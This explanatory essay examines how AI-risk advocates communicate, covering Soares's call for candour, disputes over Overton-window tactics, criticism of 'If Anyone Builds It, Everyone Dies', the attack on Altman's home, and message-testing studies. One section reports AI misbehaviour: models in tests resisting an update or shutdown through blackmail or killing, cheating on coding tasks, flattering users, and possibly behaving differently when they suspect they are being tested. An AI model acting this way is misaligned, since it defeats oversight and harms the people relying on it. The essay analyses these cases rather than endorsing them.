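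Soares replied that he hadn't meant that anyone should pretend or condescend. He wanted people to stop getting caught up in arguing whether the risk was 25% or 90%, and to say what both camps believe, that companies are building superintelligence with little idea of what they are doing. Someone who puts the risk at 25% answered that they couldn't honestly go on to say "this should stop" without saying how. Leftists in Iran had confidently said that the Shah's regime should stop, and they were right about the regime, but a great deal depended on what replaced it. Stating a complicated belief plainly can therefore take a complicated sentence.

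Another of Soares's suggestions is more open to Buck's objection. He proposed asking dismissive people what they think they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. It is fair to ask this of someone who thinks only cranks worry about AI. But a listener could name Yann LeCun in reply, and very few of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed named existential risk as their main worry. Soares claimed in the comments that almost nobody who has studied the subject thinks the danger is really small. One reader named a sceptic who puts it at around 1%, and another said the claim was wrong because they had met educated sceptics who put the risk that low. Soares answered that he had written "most anyone", not "anyone".

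Commenters in the thread also disagreed about whether courage includes insulting people. Geoffrey Miller argued that anyone who thinks AI companies endanger every child on earth should call their staff evil, and that nobody will believe the warning otherwise. Others thought that a person can do great harm without being evil. After someone brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, an alignment researcher at OpenAI said that such comparisons made him unwilling to talk to the people who made them. He had pre-ordered the book, so he was the sort of listener its authors wanted. Soares ruled that the thread could discuss whether avoiding the word "evil" was cowardly, but not whether particular people deserved it. His definition of courage supports that limit, because it requires speakers to name the main danger, but not to share every opinion they hold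 about the people causing it.

### The lesson of climate change

Two years earlier, a LessWrong writer with a doctorate in cognitive psychology had warned people in AI safety against repeating the experience of climate science. As the evidence for human-caused warming grew and experts converged, the writer said, half of the public became more sceptical. Part of the proposed explanation was that people gain socially by sharing the beliefs of those around them, so arguments for those beliefs come to mind more easily and evidence against them is unpleasant to think about. Once a subject divides people along party lines, better data may change few minds. AI had not yet divided people this way, and the writer wanted to prevent it from doing so.

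The advice that followed was mostly about manner. Speakers should listen, show respect and give people time to think. They should avoid overstating their certainty, because doing so suggests that the audience is stupid and gives it an excuse to ignore them. The writer admired Yudkowsky's list of ways AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, until noticing that he called the reasons "obvious". The writer had also tried both manners with a friend who worked in machine learning. A forceful conversation went badly. In a calmer one, the writer learned that the friend expected dangerous AI to be at least 30 years away, which gave them something definite to disagree about.

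None of this tells people to hide what they believe, so it is compatible with Soares's kind of courage. The climate example is also ambiguous. As one commenter noted, fossil fuel companies paid for campaigns to confuse the public, so scepticism might have grown however politely scientists had spoken. Another commenter thought that some climate scientists had become defensive about statistical errors because any admission would help their opponents. A third replied that people notice this defensiveness and then trust the scientists less. Both sides can therefore cite the climate debate, as they can SB 1047. Forceful scientists may have put people off, or tactical ones may have lost their trust, and with only one climate debate to study it is hard to tell how much either contributed.

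### The exchange of spring 2026

In the spring of 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, accused many effective altruists of managing their public statements instead of saying what they thought. Asked what harm the movement had done in AI, he wrote on X that it had tried to play "eleven-dimensional chess with the Overton window", and that ordinary people and politicians often react more sensibly to a frightening technology, by wanting to ban it. He aimed the criticism partly at Dario Amodei and at people around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since changed its name. He said they played down their fears to avoid looking alarmist and to build influence for later.

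The blogger Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue. Amodei had said in public that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, had said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI. They didn't believe the situation was hopeless, so they didn't call it that. Alexander added that people often told him MIRI had put them off the subject, and he accused MIRI and some campaigners of attacking their allies.

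Bensinger answered that one frank remark in an interview is not enough. He asked what uninformed people would learn from Anthropic's average statement, giving more weight to statements the company presents more prominently. He said hardly anyone outside the field knows what "really, really badly" means. He also quoted Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant", although Amodei expected very powerful AI within years.

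Buck thought both men were badly wrong about what other people believed. He knew many of the Open Philanthropy staff and said they had been reasonably honest. He thought Amodei sincerely put the chance of AI seizing control below 5%, and he considered that estimate a serious mistake. If Buck was right about Amodei's view, much of Amodei's 25% must refer to other disasters, which a listener could not have guessed from the phrase he used. Bensinger's complaint about vagueness could then be justified even though his suspicion about motives was not.

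Bensinger apologised for writing sloppily and for mixing sarcastic criticism into his summaries of other people's views, though he stood by the broader charge. Alexander withdrew his suggestion that MIRI had a strategy of undermining others. Buck had corrected Bensinger before. After Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, reviewed Soares and Yudkowsky's book, Bensinger took him to be fairly relaxed about AI. Buck pointed to a line in which MacAskill called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger had missed this plain statement even though he was a professional communicator who knew the subject.

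Anyone who accuses others of hiding their beliefs has to know what those beliefs are, and in this exchange well-informed people repeatedly got them wrong. Bensinger's question about the average statement can be answered without guessing what anyone believes. A researcher could collect a company's public statements for a year, show ordinary readers a sample weighted toward widely seen ones, and ask what chance of catastrophe the speaker seems to have in mind. If readers say 2% and the chief executive says 25% when asked directly, the company is leaving people with a false impression, whatever its reasons.

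### Whether anyone can predict the Overton window

David Manheim (2026), in *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, took up Bensinger's remark about chess that April. He accepted that the window exists and moves, but denied that anyone understands it well enough to move it on purpose. A speaker who softens a claim now so that a stronger one becomes acceptable in three years has to predict how audiences will react, how opponents and journalists will use that reaction, and how everyone will respond to them. People believe they can do this because they mostly hear about the campaigns that succeeded. The belief is also convenient, since it lets them excuse silence indefinitely by saying "the time isn't right."

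Simple arithmetic supports him. If a plan has five steps and the planner has an 80% chance of being right about each, the whole plan works about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 60% a step, it works about 8% of the time. These figures assume the steps are independent, but in practice an early surprise would probably disrupt the later steps too.

Manheim's main example is AI safety. For years, he says, many effective altruists used mild language to build credibility. Then AI improved so suddenly that the public became interested anyway, and prominent outsiders began to talk about extinction without any preparation. The cautious effective altruists had not shifted the Overton window, and they were less ready to make their case. Manheim admits that some of the early work may have helped in ways he can't trace. He also points out that Bensinger's criticism of the cautious is itself a story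 told after the event.

That last remark also applies to arguments for candour, though he doesn't take it that far. MIRI expects full candour to produce strong laws, and Leahy and Alfour expect that honesty would delay AGI, but these forecasts also involve many steps. If nobody can make such forecasts, advocates of plain speaking can't rely on them either. When the distant effects of candour and caution are equally unclear, they cancel out, and the ordinary reasons for honesty decide the matter by default. Manheim adds the practical reason that people who say what they think find out which parts of it are wrong.

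Manheim's other large example is the slogan "Defund the Police". He says activists adopted it in 2020 to make moderate reforms look reasonable by comparison, but opponents pinned it on politicians who had never supported it, and the reforms suffered. *The myth of the Overton Window*, from the newsletter Slow Boring, similarly criticises people for using a distorted version of Overton's idea as a licence to promote bad ideas deliberately. Both criticisms apply to speakers who ask for more than they want. But as a reader of Manheim's post pointed out, some activists really did want to defund the police, and for them a milder slogan would have been dishonest. Opponents could exploit the slogan whether or not the activists meant it, so honesty does not prevent the effect Manheim describes.

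Manheim also allows exceptions, saying that tactical communication can work when the audience is well defined, few steps separate the message from its effect, and the speaker soon learns the result. Lawyers who bring cases in a deliberate order are one example, and campaigns that test their wording on voters try to create similar conditions. He is unsure how far his rule applies to legislative negotiation.

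SB 1047 falls largely within those exceptions. The drafters needed a majority in two chambers and the governor's signature, and they had an answer within the year. Predicting that a milder bill would have had a better chance with Newsom requires one step of inference, while Soares's claim that the bill harmed national discussion of AI requires several. Manheim's argument therefore does not refute the drafter's theory about votes, but it also gives the drafters no reason to keep quiet about wanting more. They could have written the modest bill and told every legislator that they thought AI might kill everyone and that annual reports were only a start. They could have asked a few friendly legislators before the vote whether saying this would lose support, since that is also a one-step prediction.

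## A book for general readers and two kinds of criticism

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, and within weeks it was on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had already written more than a million words for readers of LessWrong. The book presents his case to people who haven't read that work. Many critics complained that it offers too little evidence. After an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, others criticised apocalyptic warnings in general, because they thought such language might encourage violence.

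### The argument and how the book presents it

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in roughly six steps:

1. Nobody writes the rules by which a modern AI model works. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well, and nobody can read those numbers to find out why it does what it does.
2. A system that pursues goals scores better on many tasks, so training tends to produce systems that pursue goals.
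3. Those goals only roughly match the ones the makers had in mind. Evolution in effect trained people to pass on their genes, and they invented birth control.
4. A superintelligence with goals of its own would want the resources that people need to live, and would have no reason to spare them.
5. It would win. Someone who plays chess against a top program can't predict its moves but can predict the result.
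6. Engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone. The methods must then work at the first attempt on a system that could.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must act together to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Much of the criticism concerns the third step. In the invented calculation that produced a 10% risk, the speaker gave a 40% chance that an AI's goals would conflict with human survival. Yudkowsky and Soares put that chance close to 100%, writing that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it.

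Nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is a story, and one of the book's three parts follows a fictional AI called Sable. MIRI's communications team put together an online supplement with longer answers and a page for each chapter. In the fifth chapter, for instance, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss whether an AI might keep people as trading partners or leave them alone, and MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5* replies to many other hopes.

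### Why they did not start with smaller risks

Some people who share these fears think it wiser to talk about job losses, bioterrorism or the water that data centres use. MIRI's *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page of the supplement, gives four reasons for refusing:

- It is dishonest, and people notice. Someone who argues about a problem they consider secondary will sound slightly off, and listeners will conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something.
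- It is probably unnecessary. Soares reports that honest conversations about superintelligence have gone far better than attempts to interest people in deepfakes.
- It would not solve the problem. A law against deepfakes leaves companies free to build superintelligence.
- There may be no time to lead people gradually from familiar worries to extinction.

The last two reasons will persuade only someone who already thinks the danger is large and near. The first two are predictions about audiences, like those behind Soares's call for courage, and they rest mainly on his own experience. He and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in politics.

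Other people who fear extinction predict the opposite. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, told a reporter for Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He meant starting with people's worries about their children or a data centre nearby. Scott Alexander finds such predictions suspicious because, as he writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, moderates and MIRI each sincerely hold their own view and each also happens to think its own message is better publicity. This coincidence is a reason to doubt both forecasts until somebody checks them.

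A reviewer for the magazine Arc thought that Yudkowsky and Soares play down some of their views in the book to build a coalition. They believe that a safe superintelligence would be desirable in the end, and that people who had re-engineered themselves to be more intelligent might be able to build one. If the reviewer is right, they have done a little of what they advise against. Playing down these views is less serious than hiding a fear of extinction, because the views concern what should happen after the danger has passed. But a religious reader who joined them to stop superintelligence for good might feel misled.

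### Parables where a reader expects evidence

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that "the only question that matters" for a book with this thesis is whether the thesis is correct. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that the book gives readers no good reason to think it is. The three run Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by noting that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They have a stake in the answer, but readers can check their arguments without trusting them.

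They examined the chapter on why training gives AI the wrong goals and found "effectively zero empirical research" in it. The chapter contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching Earth, and over 1,400 words about an invented company and its AI, Mink.

They ask for a theory of training that makes predictions about existing AI systems, so that people can reject the theory if the predictions fail. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for data on an unfriendly superintelligence. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would make such capable models behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had been compatible with both all along.

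The nearest thing to data that Barnett and colleagues found was in the supplement. MIRI's *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists six kinds of misbehaviour:

| What happened | Where |
|---|---|
| Blackmail, scheming and attempts to write self-spreading malware | Tests of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 |
| Nine of ten models chose to kill a person rather than accept an update, or at least acted this out | An invented scenario at Anthropic |
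| Frequent cheating on hard programming tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Antisemitic posts, and calling itself "MechaHitler" | xAI's chatbot Grok |
| Extreme flattery of users | ChatGPT, after an update |
| Feeding users' delusions, in some cases before a suicide or suicide attempt | Several chatbots |

MIRI would expect this behaviour if models had "alien drives" that only partly coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is not alien, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. They add that it is rare. They also give little weight to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its rules, because they see no need to expect that a superintelligence would live among people trying to trick it.

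Trickery does not explain every case. In the LessWrong reply *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. points out that Grok seems to have gone wrong after xAI's own staff, not outsiders trying to trick it, told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

Whether the drives are human or alien matters less than both sides think. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues thought that a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because people have selfish preferences too. The six cases show that companies cannot yet make a model behave as they intend in all conditions, which is evidence against the claim that making AI nice is easy. But they don't show that a friendly superintelligence is extremely unlikely, since a mostly decent system with occasional faults could produce the same six cases.

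MIRI also treats good and bad behaviour differently. It counts the six cases as evidence but gives little weight to the millions of ordinary helpful conversations, because companies train models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. The comparison is a little unfair to MIRI, because nobody trained the colleague over thousands of rounds to seem harmless. A job interview is a closer match, since an employer learns much more from a candidate's rudeness than from their politeness.

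Still, if good behaviour never counts against the theory, evidence can only strengthen it. MIRI could fix this by stating in advance what result in its strange and high-pressure cases would make it less worried. Claude Opus 4 shows why such a statement would need to be specific. Anthropic said that extreme actions were rare and difficult to elicit in the final version, but still more common than in earlier models. Barnett and colleagues could cite the improvement before release, while MIRI could cite the increase over earlier models.

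### Evidence about systems that do not exist

A second commenter on the forum's copy of the essay replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a test, people dismiss the test as artificial. On this view, it is silly to answer a logical argument by saying there is no empirical evidence.

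In the supplement, MIRI's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, when he could not have known that the first would be ready in six years. Szilard was right about a weapon that nobody had built, but physicists had already split uranium in the laboratory, so small experiments supported his theory. Barnett and colleagues are asking for the same kind of experimental support for arguments about AI risk.

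So the reply rebuts a demand that they did not make. It does show that missing data on superintelligence is no evidence of safety. But the book's argument depends on its premises, and several of them, such as the claim that training cannot fix a system's goals, are about how training works in practice. If nothing observed beforehand could count against those premises, they might still be true, but readers would have little reason to share the near-certainty in the book's title.

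Barnett and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they call the book's method closer to theology than to science. They expect companies to keep AI safe by gradual improvement, which is also a forecast about systems nobody has built. They can at least point to cars and aeroplanes, which became much safer this way, and to the models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became easier to control as OpenAI released them and corrected their faults.

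Barnett and colleagues' best theoretical objection is to the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change only genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every number in a model directly, so they think it is more like a person's upbringing. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably grow up to condemn it.

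That example shows that upbringing predicts what people say is wrong, but S.K. points out that people raised to disapprove of extramarital sex still have it. MIRI reports a similar gap in chatbots, which will say that encouraging a delusion is harmful and then encourage one. Fine control also has limits when different goals produce the same behaviour. A dog that fetches slippers for a biscuit and a dog that fetches them to please its owner behave the same way as long as there are biscuits. The objection therefore weakens the analogy with evolution but doesn't prove that training gives a system the goals its makers wanted.

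The two sides also disagree about the sixth step, that engineers get only one attempt. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become powerful gradually. They say Microsoft is too powerful to switch off like a tool but could not wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which people can find and correct faults. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to captive dragons that will roast their keepers once grown, even if they grow slowly.

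Much depends on whether the faults appear early. A bridge under heavier and heavier loads will probably show cracks before it collapses, but an accountant who plans to steal only when nobody checks the books will pass every audit until then. S.K. thinks leading models can probably tell when somebody is testing them, which would make them more like the accountant. Researchers can investigate this by comparing how today's models behave when they seem to suspect a test and when they don't. A large difference would support Yudkowsky and Soares, and a small one would support their critics.

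### Whether metaphors help

Reviewers who wanted the public to understand the danger disagreed about whether the parables helped. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent", with premises they never fully explain. She also said the book was not written for people like her, and she couldn't guess whether it would convince its intended readers. A reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, agreed with her that details matter but preferred reviewers who argued about them "without losing track of the big picture".

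Readers with less background also disagreed with each other. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* said the book mostly provided the simple, clear version of Yudkowsky's argument that the reviewer had wanted. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expressed disappointment at not finding the detailed account its reviewer had hoped for of how AI systems work and why attempts to make them safe are likely to fail. Transformer's *Book Review* said the world needed the warning but regrettably found the book "such a chore to read".

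*Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, another forum post, objects that parables have little or no value without evidence. That is too strict, because readers have to understand a claim before they can judge the evidence for it. One common parable compares superintelligence to people who build a road through an anthill, though they don't hate ants. It quickly corrects the mistaken idea that an AI would need to be malicious to kill people. But it gives no reason to think that an AI would be as indifferent to people as the builders are to ants.

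The dragon analogy likewise makes clear what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by saying that slow progress will not help, but Barnett and colleagues rightly object that nobody can learn from imaginary animals whether that is true. S.K., who defends the book's conclusions, calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate habit that makes his arguments look worse than they are, and summarizes the book's main points in a few paragraphs.

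Moving detail to a website seems a fair way to write for busy people, since anyone can still read it. But Yudkowsky and Soares put the six cases that come closest to evidence in the online supplement and kept the aliens and Mink in the book. A reader who never visits the website will know the stories better than the reasons for believing them, and may be unable to answer a sceptic. The condescension objection applies if Yudkowsky and Soares moved those cases because they thought ordinary readers could not follow them, but they may have thought the stories explained the point better.

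### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, his backpack reportedly contained a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives.

Before the attack, the suspect told reporters making a podcast that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". He had written online about existential risk, and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in PauseAI's public chat group. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* adds that an account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This shows at most that he knew of a bestseller on a subject that interested him,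 and is not evidence that the book led to the attack.

These reports do not explain where his beliefs came from, or why he allegedly turned to violence when almost no one else who shares them does. Fear of extinction also may not have motivated all the violence at that address. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, on suspicion of shooting at the house and released them pending investigation.

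Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry figures who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" for the firebomb. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that political groups backed by OpenAI and others also call people in AI safety "doomers" and accuse them of impeding American progress. Lehane may be right, but OpenAI's political interests are a reason to ask him for evidence.

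Abrams (2026) made a broader and more careful case in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, published by Tech Policy Press in July. Abrams argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. Examples include the Islamic State, whose apocalyptic vision helped it justify brutality, and Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who thought industrial society was a disaster for humanity. Another is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to believe in using violence to stop AI.

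Much of the blame in this account falls on the industry. Abrams quotes Elon Musk on "fundamental existential risk" and Altman telling a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was the technology industry doing significant harm to the world. If frightening language from prominent people causes violence, Lehane should have included Altman, his own chief executive, in his criticism.

Abrams's examples are all of people who turned violent, so they cannot show how often apocalyptic belief leads to violence. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is tens of millions of adults, very few of whom have attacked anyone, so the belief alone seldom makes people violent.

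Even a rare effect can matter when the audience is large. One film trailer about the danger of AI has had 5.8 million views. If a warning made one person in a million violent, an audience of that size would include about six attackers. No survey experiment with a few thousand participants could detect such an effect, and most could not measure violence at all. Abrams's claim is therefore plausible, but much harder to test than the claim that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms.

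### Condemning violence without softening the claim

Abrams argues for calmer language "whether the warnings are genuine or credible", but also calls it "absolutely necessary" for AI leaders to be open about risks. Abrams does not claim that a true warning becomes false because one listener turns violent, which would be an appeal to consequences.

Campaigners can also condemn violence without withdrawing their claim. After the attack, PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and it did not retract its warning of extinction. The Center for AI Safety had also objected to incitement by one of its own staff while continuing to warn about extinction. It parted with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he told podcast listeners that the right response to the AI race was to go to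 the companies' laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said that he regretted his words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

A condemnation of violence may not reach or persuade the few people who need to hear it. Transformer describes how somebody who believes that everyone will die might see burning a house as the lesser evil. Campaigners can use the book's conclusion to answer that reasoning directly. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any company anywhere could cause the catastrophe, so only governments acting together can prevent it. An attack on one executive would leave every other company working and make it easier for opponents to dismiss the warning. Somebody who believes that everyone will die can therefore still see that violence would be useless as well as wrong.

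Transformer also draws a comparison with the climate movement. Decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people, and political organising arguably gives angry people something better to do. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because climate change is gradual and has millions of contributors, whereas warnings about AI often describe a sudden end within years and concern a few companies with famous leaders.

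Many people who cheered the attack online also seem to have had other reasons. Transformer found jokes and offers of bail money from people outside the AI world, and linked them to anger at unaccountable billionaires. Softer language about extinction would not reduce that anger. Online comments don't reliably show what most people think, but these suggest that the firebomb appealed to some people who had no particular fear of superintelligence.

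### What each criticism could establish

Suppose a woman puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, and the book raises her estimate to 50%. Barnett and colleagues then convince her that its parables prove nothing. Her estimate should return to about 5%, because a bad argument for a conclusion is not evidence against it. If they also convince her that gradual improvement will keep AI under control, her estimate should fall below 5%. Showing this would also remove much of the case for stopping AI development worldwide.

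If somebody instead proved that apocalyptic language caused the attack on Altman's home, her estimate should not change. But anyone who warns the public would have a new reason to choose words carefully, to say early and often that violence is wrong, and to avoid giving a platform to people who talk about burning laboratories.

Whether speakers should go further and say less about extinction depends on how likely extinction is. If the chance is negligible, frightening people isn't worth even a small increase in violence. If the chance is 10%, silence could lead to far more deaths than it prevents. Abrams at first sets aside whether the warnings are credible, but ends by asking that the story people tell about AI be "based on facts and not fear". Abrams quotes Dario Amodei's call for sober, fact-based discussion as an example to follow, yet counts a warning from Amodei's company about "humans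 losing control over AI systems" among the apocalyptic ones. Deciding whether that warning is based on fact or fear requires an answer to the question that Barnett and colleagues put to Yudkowsky and Soares.

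## Choosing messages by testing them

John Sherman expects people to come to the danger of extinction indirectly, while MIRI expects them to trust a speaker who names it at once. Campaigners can check predictions like these with message testing, measuring which wordings or topics change an audience's views to choose what to say. Several groups have tested messages about AI, and messages about extinction have usually done worse than those about more familiar subjects. People who accept that result still disagree about how campaigners should respond.

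### How a message test works

Message testing starts with a list of candidates. For the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers listed what a message about AI had to achieve, brainstormed metaphors, values and topics that might achieve it, and asked an advisory group which ones campaigners could use in practice. They then tested the refined list in research that included 8,255 people across the United States.

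The simplest test is a survey experiment in which each person reads one message. Suppose 500 people read about jobs and 500 read about extinction, and 36% of the first group and 30% of the second say they would sign a petition. With groups this small, chance alone can produce a gap almost as large as those 6 points.

Testing many messages makes the result depend more on luck. If a tester divides 1,000 people among 20 messages, each message has 50 readers. Even if a third of readers would sign after any of the messages, the luckiest one would probably beat the average by about 12 percentage points. A campaign that adopts the winner may then find that it does no better than the rest. Larger samples reduce the problem. *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (The Stanford Daily, 2026) describes a climate study that compared 17 approaches using 31,324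 people, well over a thousand for each.

The texts should differ only in the feature under study, as in the headline experiments. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which researchers edited stories about AI to the same length and tone. The researchers said they weren't judging whether it was good to make people more concerned.

Message tests can't show whether a message is true, because a false message can score as well as a true one. If a leaflet overstates a data centre's water use tenfold, readers' answers won't reveal the mistake. A single survey also can't show whether a change of view lasts, and many tests record what people say they would do, which may be more than they actually do.

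### An early test of ten arguments

Katja Grace, who had led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, worked with Nathan Young on one of the early tests. In August 2024 they published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which contains short summaries of ten arguments, each with counterarguments. They showed the arguments to about 570 Americans in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. Grace described the work as "small and scrappy" in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

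Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each then read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and made the estimate again. The eleventh text was a control. It had the same heading as the others, which presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

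In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3%. This was much less than the rise of about 6 points among the Harvard audience after an evening with Nate Soares. If the arguments had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would occur about one time in fifteen.

| Effect on estimates | Argument | What it says |
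|---|---|---|
| Best | Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic |
| Best | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and widen access to them |
| Best | Speed | Events may move too fast for people to make meaningful choices |
| Middle | Second species | People dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will dominate people in the same way |
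| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare |
| Middle | Inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better |
| Poor | Black boxes | Nobody understands how these systems work, so they may do harm that nobody wanted |
| Poor | Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and big changes bring big risks |
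| Poor | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that can hurt everyone involved |
| Poor | Control | AI might contribute substantially to music |
| Worst | Expert opinion | Experts put a substantial probability on extinction or similar disempowerment |

The order of the arguments in the table is not very reliable. If the 500 people were divided evenly, about 45 read each argument, and perhaps nine of them gave a higher answer afterwards and seven a lower one. A few people answering differently could have moved an argument from one group to another.

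Participants rated the music text third most compelling, although it gave no reason to fear anything. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. But a reader of the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that the text is a good argument that AI will contribute to music, and people may have rated it on that basis. The change in estimates is probably the better measure, though it was erratic too. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

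Commenters suggested an explanation for why the argument from expert opinion came last. The argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while participants' own estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. Someone who starts at 11% and respects the experts should lower their estimate. On that reading, people understood the argument and responded sensibly, but the test counted only increases as success.

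Grace and Young also found that counterarguments reversed the result. Among 40 people who saw an argument with counterarguments listed under it, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. A campaigner who picks messages by score alone would leave the counterarguments out, but a speaker who wants to inform people has a reason to include them, perhaps with a reply to each, as one commenter proposed.

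Some of the low scores may also reflect poor wording. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, a LessWrong post, criticises the summaries for shortening expert arguments without adapting them for people new to the subject. The black-box summary described AI systems as made by "repeatedly modifying random systems in the direction of desired behaviors". The writer expected most people to understand each word but not the sentence, and suggested saying instead that a computer learns to produce certain outputs without anyone telling it how. The writer had not tested this version. One commenter, a drama teacher and trivia host, guessed that about 10 of the 100 people he regularly dealt with would follow the rewritten examples. If the criticism is right, the scores reflect the clarity of the summaries as much as the strength of the arguments.

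### Why Seismic would start with jobs and children

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, ran a larger test in October 2025. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used maximum difference scaling. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked 1,063 Americans 15 questions each. Each question showed four random messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. A message scores zero if people pick it as most compelling and least compelling about equally often.

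Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly, with existential risk scoring lowest overall. The abstract's claim that it scored lowest "across all demographics" is too strong, because it ranked worst or second worst in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

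This method forces people to choose, so one theme has to finish last even if all six would persuade them. The test shows that Americans found messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction, but the latter may still persuade some people. Three sentences are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, in which AI was a good therapist "until it made me doubt what’s even real anymore". Without that message, the theme averaged zero.

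Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of extinction messages to three features of human psychology. People avoid reminders of death and defend against them by clinging to what they already believe. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI feels unrealistic. And they engage less with things they cannot connect to their own lives. All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that nobody has tested them directly on messages about AI.

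Some of Seismic's results don't fit the first explanation well. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than inequality and mental health. The paper's best example of a subject that aroused the public is the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. It also cites *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected opinion and policy. According to the paper, viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, so nuclear war did not seem abstract. That supports the third explanation, that people need something familiar to connect with, but it also implies that they will face the prospect of mass death when they have such a connection.

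The paper also reports that around 60% of people in various polls say they worry about losing control of AI. In Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about jobs. So people do seem to worry about losing control, and the difference is in which worries they put first or which would make them act.

Even concern about jobs may not lead people to act. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

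Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories like that of Raine's death partly because of the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they remember an example. They acknowledge that his story leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, and consider vivid stories useful "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows this advice foresees a misunderstanding and benefits from it. Adding how often such deaths are known to happen would correct the misunderstanding without making the story any less true or terrible.

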